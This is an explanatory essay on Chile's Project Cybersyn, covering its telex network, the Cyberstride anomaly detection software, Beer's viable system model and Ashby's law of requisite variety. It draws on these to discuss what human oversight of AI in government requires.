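# What Chile's Project Cybersyn shows about human oversight of AI in government

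## Chile's nationalised economy and the question of human oversight

Project Cybersyn, or Synco in Spanish, was a system that Chile's government partly built between 1971 and 1973 to help people manage the industries it had nationalised. It had four parts. Cybernet was a telex network that carried typed messages between firms and the government in Santiago. Cyberstride was software that checked daily factory figures and reported only those that looked abnormal. CHECO was an experimental simulator of the Chilean economy. In the operations room, a hexagonal space with screens and armchairs, officials were to view the filtered information and make decisions together.

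The team never finished the whole system. By January 1973 it had a working prototype of every part except the simulator, as the historian of technology Eden Medina (2012) writes in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*. Cybersyn also did not contain AI in today's sense, and its Cyberstride software did not write text or give orders. Cyberstride relied on Bayesian forecasting, a statistical method that revises its estimates as each new figure comes in. According to Medina, in *Project Cybersyn*, the software used this method to classify an unusual reading as the start of a trend, a lasting jump or a temporary blip.

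Cybersyn is comparable to AI in government because its officials were to make decisions about places they could not see, based on what a computer had selected for them. Governments now use software to score people, sort cases and carry out tasks, and laws such as the European Union's AI Act require people to oversee the riskier systems. Chile faced an early version of the practical question of what those people need if they are to do more than approve decisions at the end of the process.

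### A public sector that outgrew its managers

Salvador Allende, a Socialist, beat the conservative Jorge Alessandri by 1.3 percentage points in the presidential election of September 1970, and Congress confirmed him in October. He led Popular Unity, a coalition of left-wing parties, and promised to make Chile socialist by constitutional means. The government would take over large industries and redistribute income, but it would keep elections, a free press and the rule of law. Allende's opponents therefore kept their newspapers and their seats in Congress. In July 1971 the Christian Democrats, who had governed before Allende, proposed an amendment that would have required Congress to approve every takeover.

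The state development corporation, CORFO, was responsible for nationalisation, which went quickly. By the end of 1971 the government had moved all the major mining firms and 68 other important industries into public ownership, as Medina (2005) reports in *The State Machine*. Fewer than a quarter of the firms expropriated in Allende's first year had been on the government's list of firms to nationalise, and workers sometimes seized their factories against his wishes.

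These firms also had to produce more. Average real wages in the factories rose by 30 per cent in that first year, and people spent the money. Production kept pace until the factories reached full capacity. After that, extra workers added little output, and consumption began to outpace production. CORFO had no quick way to find out where the problems were. According to Medina (2014), in *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación*, Chile's earlier economic statistics came with a six-month delay.

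CORFO ran the firms through interventors, managers whom the government appointed under a 1932 decree to replace the previous management. Many were able and dedicated, but others were unqualified and some were corrupt. This was partly because the coalition divided the posts equally among its parties, regardless of talent. Some interventors then acted as representatives of their party, and workers from rival parties at times refused to listen to them, so running a factory required negotiation between parties. The Communists, themselves part of the coalition, complained that some interventors had merely adopted the old managers' way of life, including similar houses and cars. Faster information could bring capable interventors help sooner, but it could not make incapable ones competent or persuade workers to take orders from a rival party.

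Pressure from the United States made this harder. The Church Committee's *Covert Action in Chile 1963-1973* (1975), a US Senate staff report, describes a policy of ending new bilateral aid and using American influence over international lenders to dry up credit. Credits from the US Export-Import Bank fell from $29 million in 1969 to zero in 1971. Short-term American commercial credit fell from about $300 million in the years before Allende to about $30 million in 1972. Chilean industry depended on American replacement parts, and US exports of machinery and transport equipment to Chile fell from $152.6 million in 1970 to $110 million in 1971. The Chilean economy ministry estimated that by late 1972 almost a third of the diesel trucks at the Chuquicamata copper mine could not run because they lacked parts or tyres.

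The banks gave a different reason for reducing credit. Chase Manhattan told Senate investigators that it had cut its credit lines from $31.9 million to $5 million during 1971 because Chile's economy was deteriorating. Bank of America said it had kept short-term credit near its 1970 level until Chile announced a moratorium on its debts. The anthology *Chile: The Balanced View* reproduces this testimony as evidence that credit shrank in response to Chile's own troubles. The Church Committee staff called the argument over lenders' motives unsettled, though they judged that political opposition to Allende drove US government policy more than any technical view of Chile's finances. Both accounts can be true, since private banks may have responded to risk while Washington acted for political reasons. Either way, factories had less credit to buy replacement parts, even though they could report a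 missing part by telex within the day.

### A letter to a cybernetician

Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer, held the third-highest post at CORFO, the one closest to the daily running of the nationalised factories. As a student he had worked for the Chilean team of SIGMA, a consulting company led by the British management theorist Stafford Beer, and he had read Beer's books. On 13 July 1971 he wrote to Beer that he could now apply "scientific views on management and organization" on a national scale, and he asked for advice. Beer replied on 29 July that he would give up any of his current contracts for the chance to take part: "I believe your country is really going to do it." Beer reached Santiago on 4 November.

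Beer's field was cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener had described in 1948 as the study of "control and communication in the animal and the machine". A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, compares it with a target and switches the heating on or off, so information about the last result governs the next action. Cyberneticians looked for such feedback loops in bodies, machines and organisations. Beer was most interested in how a firm could stay stable without its head office taking over decisions that its parts could make themselves, and he built his viable system model around that problem.

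In Chile this was also a political question. Beer recalled that Allende, at their meeting on 12 November, insisted on a system that was "decentralizing, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic". Medina points out that Beer is the source of this quotation, which he published ten years after the meeting, and that he told the story again in an interview thirty years after it, though the interpreter at the meeting confirmed his account. In a conversation with the French writer Régis Debray, which Medina also quotes, Allende said that his government favoured a centralised economy and that firms would have to carry out its production plans. If he meant both statements, a "decentralizing" system could at most have let factories choose how to meet the targets the government set.

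### What oversight requires

Human oversight means people checking a system's output, with the power to correct or stop it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an organisation has to set it up deliberately, by assigning the task to particular people and training them for it. They measure its success by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. They also warn of an illusion of control when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm but gives them no means of doing so.

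Meaningful human control is a stricter standard. It calls for overseers who have the information, time, skill and authority to change the outcome, and who can answer for it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, break a very similar standard into four conditions:

- **Causal power:** some action open to the overseer would actually avert the harm.
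- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough to recognise the danger and to pick that action.
- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on the action and carry it through, which hours of dull monitoring may prevent.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to avert the harm.

All four conditions have to hold at once. A person has only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option" if their stop button is broken or if the organisation disregards their objections by default.

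In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control of a system, which *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) summarises. "Tracking" requires the system's behaviour to respond to the moral reasons that matter to the people concerned. "Tracing" requires a link from its decisions back to a person who understands the system, technically and morally. Neither condition requires a person to approve each output. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) gives the example of drones in an emergency, where no human needs to direct every movement provided that people and institutions control the mission, its limits and the points at which someone steps in.

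This wider view suits large organisations, where control never sits with one person, but a knowledgeable designer somewhere in the chain may satisfy the tracing condition while the official on duty can do nothing. Sterz and colleagues' conditions apply to a particular person in a particular post, so they are easier to check against a historical record. Tracking also poses a problem with AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) observes that a system can track the reasons closest to an action perfectly and still fail to track the more distant ones. For example, it may follow an instruction exactly but defeat its purpose.

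### Systems that advise, filter or act

How people lose control of a system depends on what it does. Some systems advise an official, who then decides. The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice even when other available information shows it to be wrong. Other systems filter what the official sees. Their worst errors are omissions, because officials cannot overrule the exclusion of a case they never see. Still other systems act on their own, for instance by stopping a payment, and a person must be able to halt them in time or undo the result.

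A product's name does not settle which kind of system it is. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish decision support, in which a human makes the substantive decision, from automation in which a human merely approves a result the computer has already fixed. They argue that the second arrangement gives an automated process only the appearance of human oversight. An advisory score can end up working this way if officials have only a few seconds for each case or need a superior's permission to disagree. One tool may also combine two functions. Gaube and colleagues describe hospital software that estimates the probability of bleeding in a brain scan, which is advice, and highlights the suspect regions, which directs the radiologist's attention and so comes close to filtering.

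Cyberstride mainly filtered factory data, and CHECO was meant to advise officials by letting them test policies before adopting them. No part of Cybersyn controlled a factory. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, an alarm like Cyberstride's is passive oversight, because people step in only after the software flags an anomaly. Here people were using a computer to oversee factories, while the present debate is mostly about people overseeing the computer. Chile needed both kinds of oversight, because somebody had to choose which figures the software would watch and what range counted as normal. An official who saw only the exceptions could not tell whether a factory with no alarms was healthy or its range was badly chosen.

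### What one unfinished project can show

Four aspects of the Chilean record are relevant to AI. The first is what information left the factory, how long it took to arrive and what was lost on the way. The second is whether the people who received it trusted it. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) describes two opposite failures of trust, in which officials believe a system too readily or ignore it because they do not understand it. The third is local autonomy, or how much room a factory had to correct a fault before someone higher up intervened. The fourth is political vulnerability. Cybersyn depended on a few patrons in a government with powerful enemies, and the military coup of September 1973 ended both the government and the project.

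A single case can reveal a mechanism, because letters, designs and printouts let researchers follow a message from one desk to the next. If managers in Chile disregarded warnings that arrived too late to be useful, a benefits office with stale data could fail in the same way. One two-year project cannot show how often offices fail this way. It also offers no comparison, because nobody ran the same economy without the telex network, and the party quotas, the credit squeeze and the strikes all had effects at the same time. Medina concludes that, because the project was interrupted, it is impossible to say what the complete system would have done for Chile's revolution.

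Differences in technology also limit the comparison. Engineers could read Cyberstride's ranges and argue about them, but nobody can do that with the billions of numerical settings inside a language model. Firms sent in their figures once a day, which left people time to think. Lessons from Chile should therefore apply best where the cause was organisational, involving who received a warning and what they had the authority to do about it, and least where the outcome depends on how the machine computes or how fast it works.

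Much of the evidence comes from Beer and the engineers, who had reason to remember the project. Medina also interviewed Vicente Poblete, whom the government had appointed to manage the Yarur textile mill, one of the first factories on the network. In a three-hour interview in 2003, Poblete recalled other episodes from the mill but not the computer system. Cybersyn may never have mattered much to him, but he was also an old man who had spent 744 days in a prison camp under the dictatorship, so his forgetting is weak evidence about what he did with the system in 1972.

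## The theory of regulation behind the project

Beer based his case for filtering information and leaving most decisions to the factories on the law of requisite variety, which the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proved in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Beer also took the term "variety" from Ashby. In cybernetics, it means the number of distinguishable states a system can be in, so a lamp that is either on or off has a variety of two. Under the law, a regulator with too few distinct responses cannot keep outcomes within a target range.

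### Counting disturbances and responses

Ashby modeled regulation as a game between two players, D and R, using a table with one row for every disturbance and one column for every response. D picks a row. R sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where the two meet is the outcome. R wins if the outcome is acceptable. R can be a thermostat responding to the weather, or a factory manager responding to breakdowns and late deliveries.

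The law holds under one condition: no outcome may appear twice in the same column. In other words, if R gives the same response to two different disturbances, two different outcomes follow. The rest is counting. Each response can turn at most one disturbance into any particular outcome. With three responses, at most three disturbances can end in the same outcome, and in general:

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

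Suppose a weaving shed starts each day anywhere from 1 to 12 bales of yarn short, and its store can release 1, 2 or 3 bales. Releasing 2 bales every day would leave 12 possible results, from one bale too many to ten too few. If the storekeeper instead matches the release to the shortage, shortages of 1, 2 and 3 bales all end at zero, shortages of 4, 5 and 6 all end at three bales short, and so on. This leaves four possible results, and no rule can leave fewer, because 12 ÷ 3 = 4. Reducing them to two would require six different release amounts.

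| Bales the store can release | Responses | Fewest possible outcomes | Bales still short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 only | 1 | 12 | from −1 to 10 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 | 4 | 0, 3, 6 or 9 |
| 1 to 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 or 6 |
| 1 to 12 | 12 | 1 | 0 |

The law limits how many outcomes remain, but those outcomes may still be bad. A shed that is nine bales short, for example, may have to stop its looms. A regulator with enough responses may also fail because they are the wrong ones. In one of Ashby's tables, R has four responses to five disturbances and can always force one particular outcome, but D can always prevent another.

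Measuring variety in bits, as logarithms to base 2, turns the division into a subtraction. Twelve disturbances amount to 3.58 bits and three responses to 1.58, which leaves 2 bits, or four outcomes. This form connects regulation with communication, because R cannot match its response to a disturbance unless information about the disturbance reaches it. In one of Ashby's exercises, a ship's wheel can take any of 50 positions each second, and its engine telegraph can signal one of nine speeds every five seconds. Together they carry about 6.3 bits per second, so the crew cannot fully counteract gusts and shoals that vary faster than that. An official in Santiago with a hundred possible remedies faces the same limit if the factory reports once a day and the problem changes every hour.

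Ashby wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment". It concerns which arrangements of a table are possible, so no new machine could disprove it. But only observation can show whether a real factory meets the law's condition.

### Two remedies, and why Beer kept control local

A regulator with too few responses for the situations it faces can reduce the variety that reaches it or widen its own range of responses. Raul Espejo, who was the project's operations director, calls these attenuation and amplification in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (2022).

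Spare stock is a simple form of attenuation. Suppose yarn kept beside the looms absorbs small differences between shortages, so that two different shortages have the same effect under any one response. With the same three responses, the law would then permit as few as two outcomes instead of four. The online entry *The Law of Requisite Variety* adds a term, K, for this buffering and writes the law in logarithmic form as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where E is the outcome. Ashby compares a tortoise, whose shell blocks every blow alike, with a fencer, who wears no armour and must see each thrust coming.

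Filtering a report is a riskier kind of attenuation than keeping yarn beside the looms, which reduces the disturbance itself. When a summary leaves out small shortages, the official sees fewer of them, but they still reach the looms unless someone closer to the work deals with them. An exception report like Cyberstride's therefore depends on the factories being able to handle whatever it leaves out.

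Beer wanted the parts of an organisation to handle most disturbances themselves. For example, a firm might have three plants, each facing 12 possible disturbances independent of those at the others. Together the plants can be in 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 states, so a head office trying to hold each plant to a single outcome would need 1,728 combinations of instructions. If each plant has six responses of its own and cuts its outcomes to two, head office has only eight combinations left to handle. Espejo calls this remainder "residual variety". He warns that a centre can also reduce variety by coercion, as he says the Soviet system did, and says the reduction should leave the parts their autonomy.

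The centre's task is less hopeless than the figure of 1,728 suggests. Measured in bits, the load from three plants is three times the load from one, so a head office with triple the capacity could cope in principle. The case for local control therefore depends partly on how much information the centre can take in and how fast it can respond, and better computers can improve both. The case is also weaker when the plants' problems share a cause. If all three run out of the same imported dye, head office may notice the pattern before any of them does.

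Successful local control also hides the disturbances it corrects. Ashby gives the example of choosing between two water baths after testing both against similar disturbances. The better one keeps its temperature so steady that nobody could tell from the record what the disturbances had been. Officials who watch only a factory's results may likewise see no difference between one that has survived ten crises and one that has had none, and they cannot tell how close either is to running out of remedies.

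### Five functions in a textile firm

The viable system model was Beer's attempt to build these ideas into an organisation. Medina explains it through a Chilean state firm with three plants. In a textile firm, these might be a spinning mill, a weaving shed and a dye works, and the five functions, which Beer numbered as systems, would work as follows:

1. System 1 consists of the plants. Each runs its own production, within limits that keep the whole firm in balance, and generates figures such as energy use, raw materials consumed and attendance.
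2. System 2 carries those figures between the plants and up to the operations director. If the spinning mill slows down, the weaving shed can change its schedule before the yarn runs out.
3. System 3 is the operations director, who is responsible for the normal running of the plants together and might, for example, divide a scarce material among them.
4. System 4 is a department for development and planning, where managers discuss the firm's future. It also links the daily running of the plants with the top of the firm.
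5. System 5 is the interventor, who sets the firm's general direction and the output it has to reach.

Suppose a pump fails in the dye works. The plant tries to fix it first, and then the operations director does. If the fault is serious and they have not corrected it within a recovery period, an algedonic signal alerts Systems 4 and 5. Only then do those systems intervene in production. Otherwise, they can plan next year's cloth.

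Medina cautions that this chain of management is hypothetical. Most of Chile's nationalised firms had nothing resembling System 4. The Cybersyn prototype operated one level up, in the management of CORFO.

Beer believed that the same five functions recur at every level of organisation, a property called recursion. A plant has its own five systems. It is also part of System 1 in a firm, the firm is part of System 1 in an industrial sector, and the sector is part of System 1 in the nationalised economy. An interventor is therefore at the top of one diagram and inside System 1, the lowest function, of the next. The designers saw this as a great advantage, since in theory one management system would serve everywhere from the shop floor to the presidential palace.

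Beer's model was hard to apply. Espejo recalls the team asking whether a firm's finance department was an operating unit in its own right, and whether quality control belonged to System 1, 3 or 4. They could not always tell which level they were modelling. *Brain of the Firm*, the book Beer had brought to Santiago in manuscript, did not answer such questions, so the team asked Beer or worked out the answers themselves. Two competent engineers could presumably have modelled the same factory differently, so that different people received its alerts.

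### Allende at the top of the model

Beer explained the model to Allende at La Moneda, the presidential palace, on 12 November 1971, with only his interpreter, Roberto Cañete, present. Allende had trained as a pathologist and, by Beer's account, immediately understood the comparison with the nervous system. He then set out his political demands for the system. When Beer came to System 5, which he had reserved for the president, Allende said that here at last was "el pueblo", the people. Allende gave Beer permission to continue.

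The theory supports two of Allende's three demands. It gives a good reason to decentralise, because local managers can absorb variety that would overwhelm a ministry. It also gives a reason to cut bureaucracy, since plants need not send reports of ordinary days upwards. It offers no particular support for workers' participation, because a plant needs the same range of responses to meet its disturbances whether the workers or the interventor chooses among them.

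Allende's remark about the people raises a similar problem. Medina reads it as expressing his view of the presidency, in which political leadership and the popular will were more or less the same. Voters can choose who occupies System 5, but the diagram shows no way for them to correct that person between elections. Beer's idea for this was a dial on which people could show how satisfied they were, but the statistician Cosma Shalizi observes in notes on Medina's book that it never got beyond a handful of prototypes.

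### Who decides what the whole needs

Beer allowed the upper systems to overrule a plant for the good of the whole, but said they should make "only that degree of intervention that is required to maintain cohesiveness". A minister who rearranges a mill's shifts out of impatience would break this rule. The rule is weak because the people it is meant to restrain also judge when cohesion is at risk. Peter Checkland, reviewing one of Beer's later books in 1980, feared a "negative utopia" of units that were autonomous in name but had only as much freedom as the system could tolerate.

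In *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?*, Thomas (2006) collects several such objections and defends Beer against them. The harshest came from John Adams, who in 1973 called the model "a fully elaborated and computerized model of a tyranny" and said it would work just as well for a dog and its trainer. Beer had claimed that one could compute how much liberty a system should allow if its objectives were known. Adams replied that Chile's crisis was a dispute about objectives. Werner Ulrich argued in 1981 that a system built on the model regulates itself but takes its purposes from outside, and that Cybersyn would therefore only help Chilean workers become better tools of production.

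Thomas answers with the philosopher A. J. Ayer's analysis of freedom, in which a person's freedom depends on what obstructs them within their range of choice, how wide that range is, and who or what sets its limits. Higher production can widen the range for people who lack food and housing. Allende's coalition estimated in its programme that half of children under 15 were malnourished, so Ulrich was too quick to dismiss productivity as a mere efficiency goal.

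Thomas's reply about who fixes the limits is that the model is value-free and cannot be blamed for how people use it, so we have to judge the government separately. Thomas applies Karl Popper's test of whether citizens can replace their rulers without bloodshed, and concludes that Allende's government was not hostile to freedom in this sense. This is a reasonable defence of Allende, but it concedes much of what Adams said about the theory. A dictatorship could organise its factories using the same model, because the model does not include the elections and free press that distinguished Allende's Chile from a dictatorship.

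Variety is also hard to count, because an observer has to decide which differences matter. The weaving shed has 12 possible shortages if the storekeeper counts in bales, two if he asks only whether the looms can run, and many more if he distinguishes grades of yarn. Beer held that the task was to match states rather than count them. That is sensible, since 60 ways to reallocate yarn are no help when a motor burns out, but it means the law rarely yields a number for a real organisation. Espejo draws the variety of an environment, an organisation and its management as seven lines, three lines and one, and calls the measurement "impressionistic".

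The viable system model is even harder to test. Thomas finds it difficult to imagine an observation that would refute it as a model of a social organisation, because viability has so many conditions. If a firm collapses, a defender of the model can usually find that one of the five functions was missing.

Espejo argues that sceptics have focused on Cybersyn's technology, when its great contribution was the viable system model, which concerns relationships between people. He grants that the operations room displayed a lot of information but offered few ways to send decisions out. When he supplied companies with a successor to Cyberstride in the 1980s, he found that they cared less about the software than about understanding how their own organisations worked. He also describes power in terms of variety, arguing that whoever can make more distinctions in a situation, and has more actions available,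 has more influence over the result. By that reasoning, the person who decides what a filter lets through has an advantage over the official who reads only what gets through.

Espejo's company advised organisations on the model, so he is hardly a neutral judge. His customers' interest shows that they found the model helpful, not that it made their firms last longer. But his reply does change what counts as success. If Cybersyn was mainly about relationships, a working telex line or a correct forecast would be weak evidence that it succeeded. An evaluator would have to find out whether factories corrected their own faults and whether the centre refrained from intervening while they did.

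### Local knowledge and a planning simulation

In Ashby's game, both players can see the whole table of disturbances, responses and outcomes. The economist Friedrich Hayek's objection to central planning was, in effect, that nobody has such a table. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) sets out the debate behind this objection. Ludwig von Mises had argued that without markets for factories and machines, there would be no prices for comparing production plans. Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could set prices by trial and error, revising them whenever shortages or surpluses appeared. Hayek moved the argument from calculation to knowledge. The knowledge a planner needs is scattered among many people, depends on local circumstances and is often tacit, meaning those who have it could not easily write it down. It also changes while the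 planner is collecting it. Prices pass on some of this knowledge without anyone gathering it in one place.

Despite their different politics, Hayek and Beer both wanted the person on the spot to act. Hayek relied on prices to carry information from one place to another, while Beer relied on performance figures and alerts. Under Beer's scheme, a mechanic who can hear that a bearing is about to fail need not report it if he can replace it. If he has no spare, his plant's output figure falls and an alert goes up to officials, but they do not know, as he does, which substitute part would fit.

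Hayek's objection also applies with more force to the Chilean government's production targets than to the software that reported unusual readings. Shalizi points out that Cybersyn was "in no sense a planning system" and could not replace a market, because managers and officials still had to find an alternative supplier themselves after a warning. Fernández Salguero notes that prices are also incomplete, since they do not automatically reflect people's rights, the distribution of income or damage to the environment.

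Fernández Salguero also describes and criticises a simulation that compares a planner with two kinds of market. Each simulated economy has 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner is an algorithm that receives an imprecise estimate of demand and calculates how much every sector must produce. Sectors supply one another as well as consumers, so total output x must satisfy x = Ax + d, where A records the inputs that each unit of output uses and d is final demand. The solution is x = (I − A)⁻¹d. The planner then caps production at each sector's capacity and, where capacity permits, raises the output of essential sectors to at least 94 per cent of demand.

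In the market version, firms adjust their output based on the profit they expect, and prices respond to shortages over ten rounds. The "meta-market" has smoother prices and more reserve supply. A scoring function, where lower is better, combines 11 kinds of loss, including unmet need, inequality, corruption and violations of rights, under 25 weightings.

| Mean loss in the simulation | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
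|---|---|---|---|
| 10 training economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| 5 economies held back for testing | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| 100 additional economies | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.287 |

The planner won in all of these economies. A search for shocks that would make the planner lose to the meta-market found none, but the search ran for only 18 steps in each of five types of economy. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left about 8 per cent of essential demand unmet, compared with 78 per cent for the market.

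Fernández Salguero's own audit explains much of this margin. The program assigns firms to sectors at random and never lets them move, so in a representative economy 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm. Only the planner has a rule for protecting essential goods. The code fixes the planner's violations of rights at zero, so no test could have detected abuse by the planner. Most importantly, the program gives the planner the true table of inputs, every sector's capacity and a signal derived from hidden local information. Because this is most of the information Hayek said a real planner would lack, the planner's win does not answer his objection.

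The simulation does not vindicate Beer either. Although the paper's title includes the word "polycentric", meaning governed by several partly independent centres, the planner is a single algorithm. The simulation has no regional councils and no plants with authority over their own affairs, and Fernández Salguero leaves such a design to future versions. It does show that the arithmetic is fast, since calculations for a production network of 2,600 sectors took less than a hundredth of a second. Getting truthful and timely figures into the table is harder, and a faster computer alone does not do that.

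### What theory can establish about oversight

Ashby's law can be used to show that an overseer lacks the means to do the job. Where the law applies, diligence and training cannot make up for missing responses. But it applies only if different errors lead to different outcomes under the same response, which has to be checked in each case. Suppose that software can miscalculate a benefit in 12 ways, and that the official in charge can only approve or refuse the payment. Approval sends out 12 different wrong sums, but refusal leads to no payment whatever the error, so the condition fails. A stop button can therefore be effective with only one response, but it is a poor substitute for correction because the claimants get nothing. To pay each of them the right amount, the official needs 12 different corrections and a way to tell which error has occurred.

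Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight, and the law bears on two of them, causal power and epistemic access. It does not cover whether the official is too tired to act or wants to prevent the harm. A regulator with enough variety on paper also fails if a warning arrives after production has stopped, and no one can deduce from the law how long a factory's figures will take to reach Santiago or whether a manager who receives a warning will believe it.

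## The design documents: how a factory reading was meant to reach decision makers

Beer drew up the plan for Project Cybersyn in eight days, during his first visit to Santiago in November 1971. Factories would send a few figures every day to a computer in the capital, and any warning would reach the factory's managers before anyone above them. Beer promised a first version, covering a sample of firms, by 1 March 1972.

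The fullest account of this design is in the chapters Beer added to the second edition of *Brain of the Firm* in 1981. He wrote them years after the coup, but he quotes at length from his reports of the time and reproduces two of the project's schedules. These papers are strong evidence of what the team intended and when, but not that a mill manager ever acted on a warning. They also make it possible to trace the route the team planned for a single figure, such as the day's output of a weaving shed.

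### Choosing what to measure

Before the shed could report anything, someone had to decide which of its figures mattered. Engineers from CORFO and from INTEC, the state technology institute, visited factories, met workers and managers, and drew a flow chart of each plant. They drew each important process as a box, sized by quantity, and each movement of material as a line that was thicker for heavier flows, so a reader could quickly see where most of the yarn went. Gui Bonsiepe, a German designer who led INTEC's industrial design group, standardised the charts with his team, down to the colours and the curve of the corners, so anyone who had learned to read one chart could read them all.

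Beer preferred pictures to accounts for a practical reason. The workers' committees and interventors running the factories needed something they could understand without training in bookkeeping. They had replaced the foreign managers, most of whom left Chile when the government took over their factories. Many of those managers took the records with them, sometimes even the order books.

The engineers used the chart to pick the few figures worth watching every day. These were typically stocks of raw material and finished goods, and the output of any process that could hold up the rest. Beer also wanted a measure of social unease. The best he could think of was absenteeism, measured by comparing the number of workers on the payroll with the number who turned up.

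Medina reports that a plant usually had about five variables. Beer recalls that ten or a dozen indices were enough, though he may have been counting differently, since each variable produced more than one ratio. On either count, the engineers left out most of what went on in a factory. If cloth quality was not among the chosen figures, it could fall for months without setting off an alert.

A factory could add its own indices without telling anyone what they measured. The computer would still monitor the numbers and report any change to that factory's managers. An index with a secret meaning would have been useless to CORFO, so this option is one of the clearest signs that Beer wanted the system to serve the factories too.

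### Three ratios

Nobody can compare metres of cloth with tonnes of cement, so Beer turned every figure into ratios. He began by defining three levels of achievement. Actuality is what a plant manages now. Capability is what it could do now, with the same resources and under the same constraints, if people really worked at it. Potentiality is what it ought to be doing if it developed its resources and removed the constraints, using only methods already known to be feasible. The ratios follow from these:

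- **Productivity** = actuality ÷ capability
- **Latency** = capability ÷ potentiality
- **Performance** = productivity × latency, which equals actuality ÷ potentiality

Suppose the weaving shed produces 60 rolls of cloth a day. It could produce 80 as it stands, and 100 with a better layout and new loom parts. Its productivity is 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75, its latency is 80 ÷ 100 = 0.80, and its performance is 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. For quantities where less is better, such as hours of labour per roll, the fractions are inverted.

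Beer included latency to expose a kind of manager who looks good in ordinary accounts. Suppose a new manager saves money by dismissing skilled weavers and neglecting the spare looms. The shed's capability falls from 80 rolls to 64 while its output stays at 60. Productivity rises to 0.94, which looks like a success, but latency falls to 0.64 and performance stays at 0.60. Profits would probably rise that year as well. Beer thought irresponsible cost-cutters like this were doing more than anyone else to wreck industry, because the accounts did not record what they had used up.

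This worked only if somebody kept the capability figure up to date. Capability and potentiality were stored values that the engineers agreed with each factory's management. If nobody revised the figure of 80 after the weavers left, all three ratios would stay the same. Managers also had an interest in agreeing to a low capability, since that would make their factory's productivity look higher from then on.

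Beer expected "severe arguments" over both values. He answered that their exact level mattered little as long as nobody could change them at will, because the useful information was in how the ratios changed over time. That rule makes both cheating and honest corrections harder.

### From the factory to the mainframe

Once a day, the firm typed its figures into a telex machine. According to Medina, the state telecommunications company had 400 of these in storage, which the previous government had bought but never installed. Existing microwave links for tracking satellites carried messages from Arica, in the far north, to Puerto Montt, and radio extended the network to Punta Arenas, at the southern tip of the country. According to Espejo, the figures went to CORFO and then to the National Computer Corporation, ECOM, which processed them and produced exception reports.

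Beer would have preferred to put a small computer in every factory. Chile could not afford them, and ECOM could spare time on only one of its four mainframes, so all the figures had to go to Santiago. Beer insisted that the reason was money and that he did not intend to centralise the economy. Even so, a factory's data went through the capital before the results came back, so a government could have used the figures to give orders without rebuilding anything.

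At ECOM, the software first compared the shed's figure with a sample of about 60 earlier ones, to check that it plausibly belonged to the same series. A figure mistyped as 600 rolls instead of 60 would fail this test. The software then looked up the shed's capability and potentiality and calculated the three ratios. It also adjusted the ratios mathematically, because values that cannot exceed 1 form a lopsided distribution, which makes standard statistical tests unreliable. After these steps, it assessed whether anything had really changed, which was the question that mattered to the manager.

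### Telling a bad day from a lasting fall

Beer commissioned the London branch of the consulting firm Arthur Andersen to write the first version of Cyberstride. The team had already settled on a statistical method when Alan Dunsmuir, who ran the job there, telephoned Beer one night about an article in the December 1971 issue of a research journal. Beer stayed up all night reading it, and the next day the team replaced their method with the one it described, although nobody knew how well it would perform.

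In *A Bayesian Approach to Short-term Forecasting*, Harrison and Stevens addressed a common weakness of forecasting systems, whose predictions tend to go wrong after a sudden change in a series or a one-off disturbance. Their method assigns a probability to each such event and updates it as more figures arrive. Cyberstride used the method to weigh four explanations for a new figure: a one-off blip, a lasting step, a new trend, or ordinary chance variation with no underlying change.

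A simplified calculation, with invented settings, shows how this works. Suppose the shed's productivity is normally 0.75, but it reads 0.63 one day and 0.64 the next. The assumptions are:

- Before the first reading, the probability of no change is 94 per cent. A blip, a step and a trend have 2 per cent each.
- On normal days, readings scatter around 0.75 in a bell curve with a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 0.03.
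- A blip or a step shifts the figure up or down, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A blip has gone by the next day, while a step stays.
- A trend moves the figure by the same amount each day, with a standard deviation of 0.04 per day.

To update the probabilities, multiply each one by the height of that explanation's bell curve at 0.63, which measures how well it predicted the reading. If nothing has changed, 0.63 is four standard deviations below normal and the height is only 0.0045. It is 1.97 for a blip or a step and 0.45 for a trend. The products are:

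- no change: 0.94 × 0.0045 = 0.004
- blip: 0.02 × 1.97 = 0.039
- step: 0.02 × 1.97 = 0.039
- trend: 0.02 × 0.45 = 0.009

Dividing each product by their total, about 0.092, gives the new probabilities. A blip and a step each have a probability of 43 per cent. They predict the same thing for the first day, so no calculation could tell them apart yet.

The second reading does separate them. The figure should return to about 0.75 after a blip but stay near 0.64 after a step. A reading near 0.64 is about 600 times as likely after a step as after a blip. Under a trend, the figure should fall further, to about 0.60, so a trend remains possible but is less likely than a step.

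| Explanation | Before (%) | After 0.63 (%) | After 0.63, then 0.64 (%) | After 0.63, then 0.74 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 94 | 4.6 | under 0.1 | 9.2 |
| Passing blip | 2 | 42.9 | 0.1 | 86.7 |
| Lasting step | 2 | 42.9 | 88.8 | 3.6 |
| New trend | 2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 0.4 |

The last column shows what would have happened if productivity had recovered to 0.74 on the second day. A blip would then have been by far the best explanation, and the manager could have left the shed alone.

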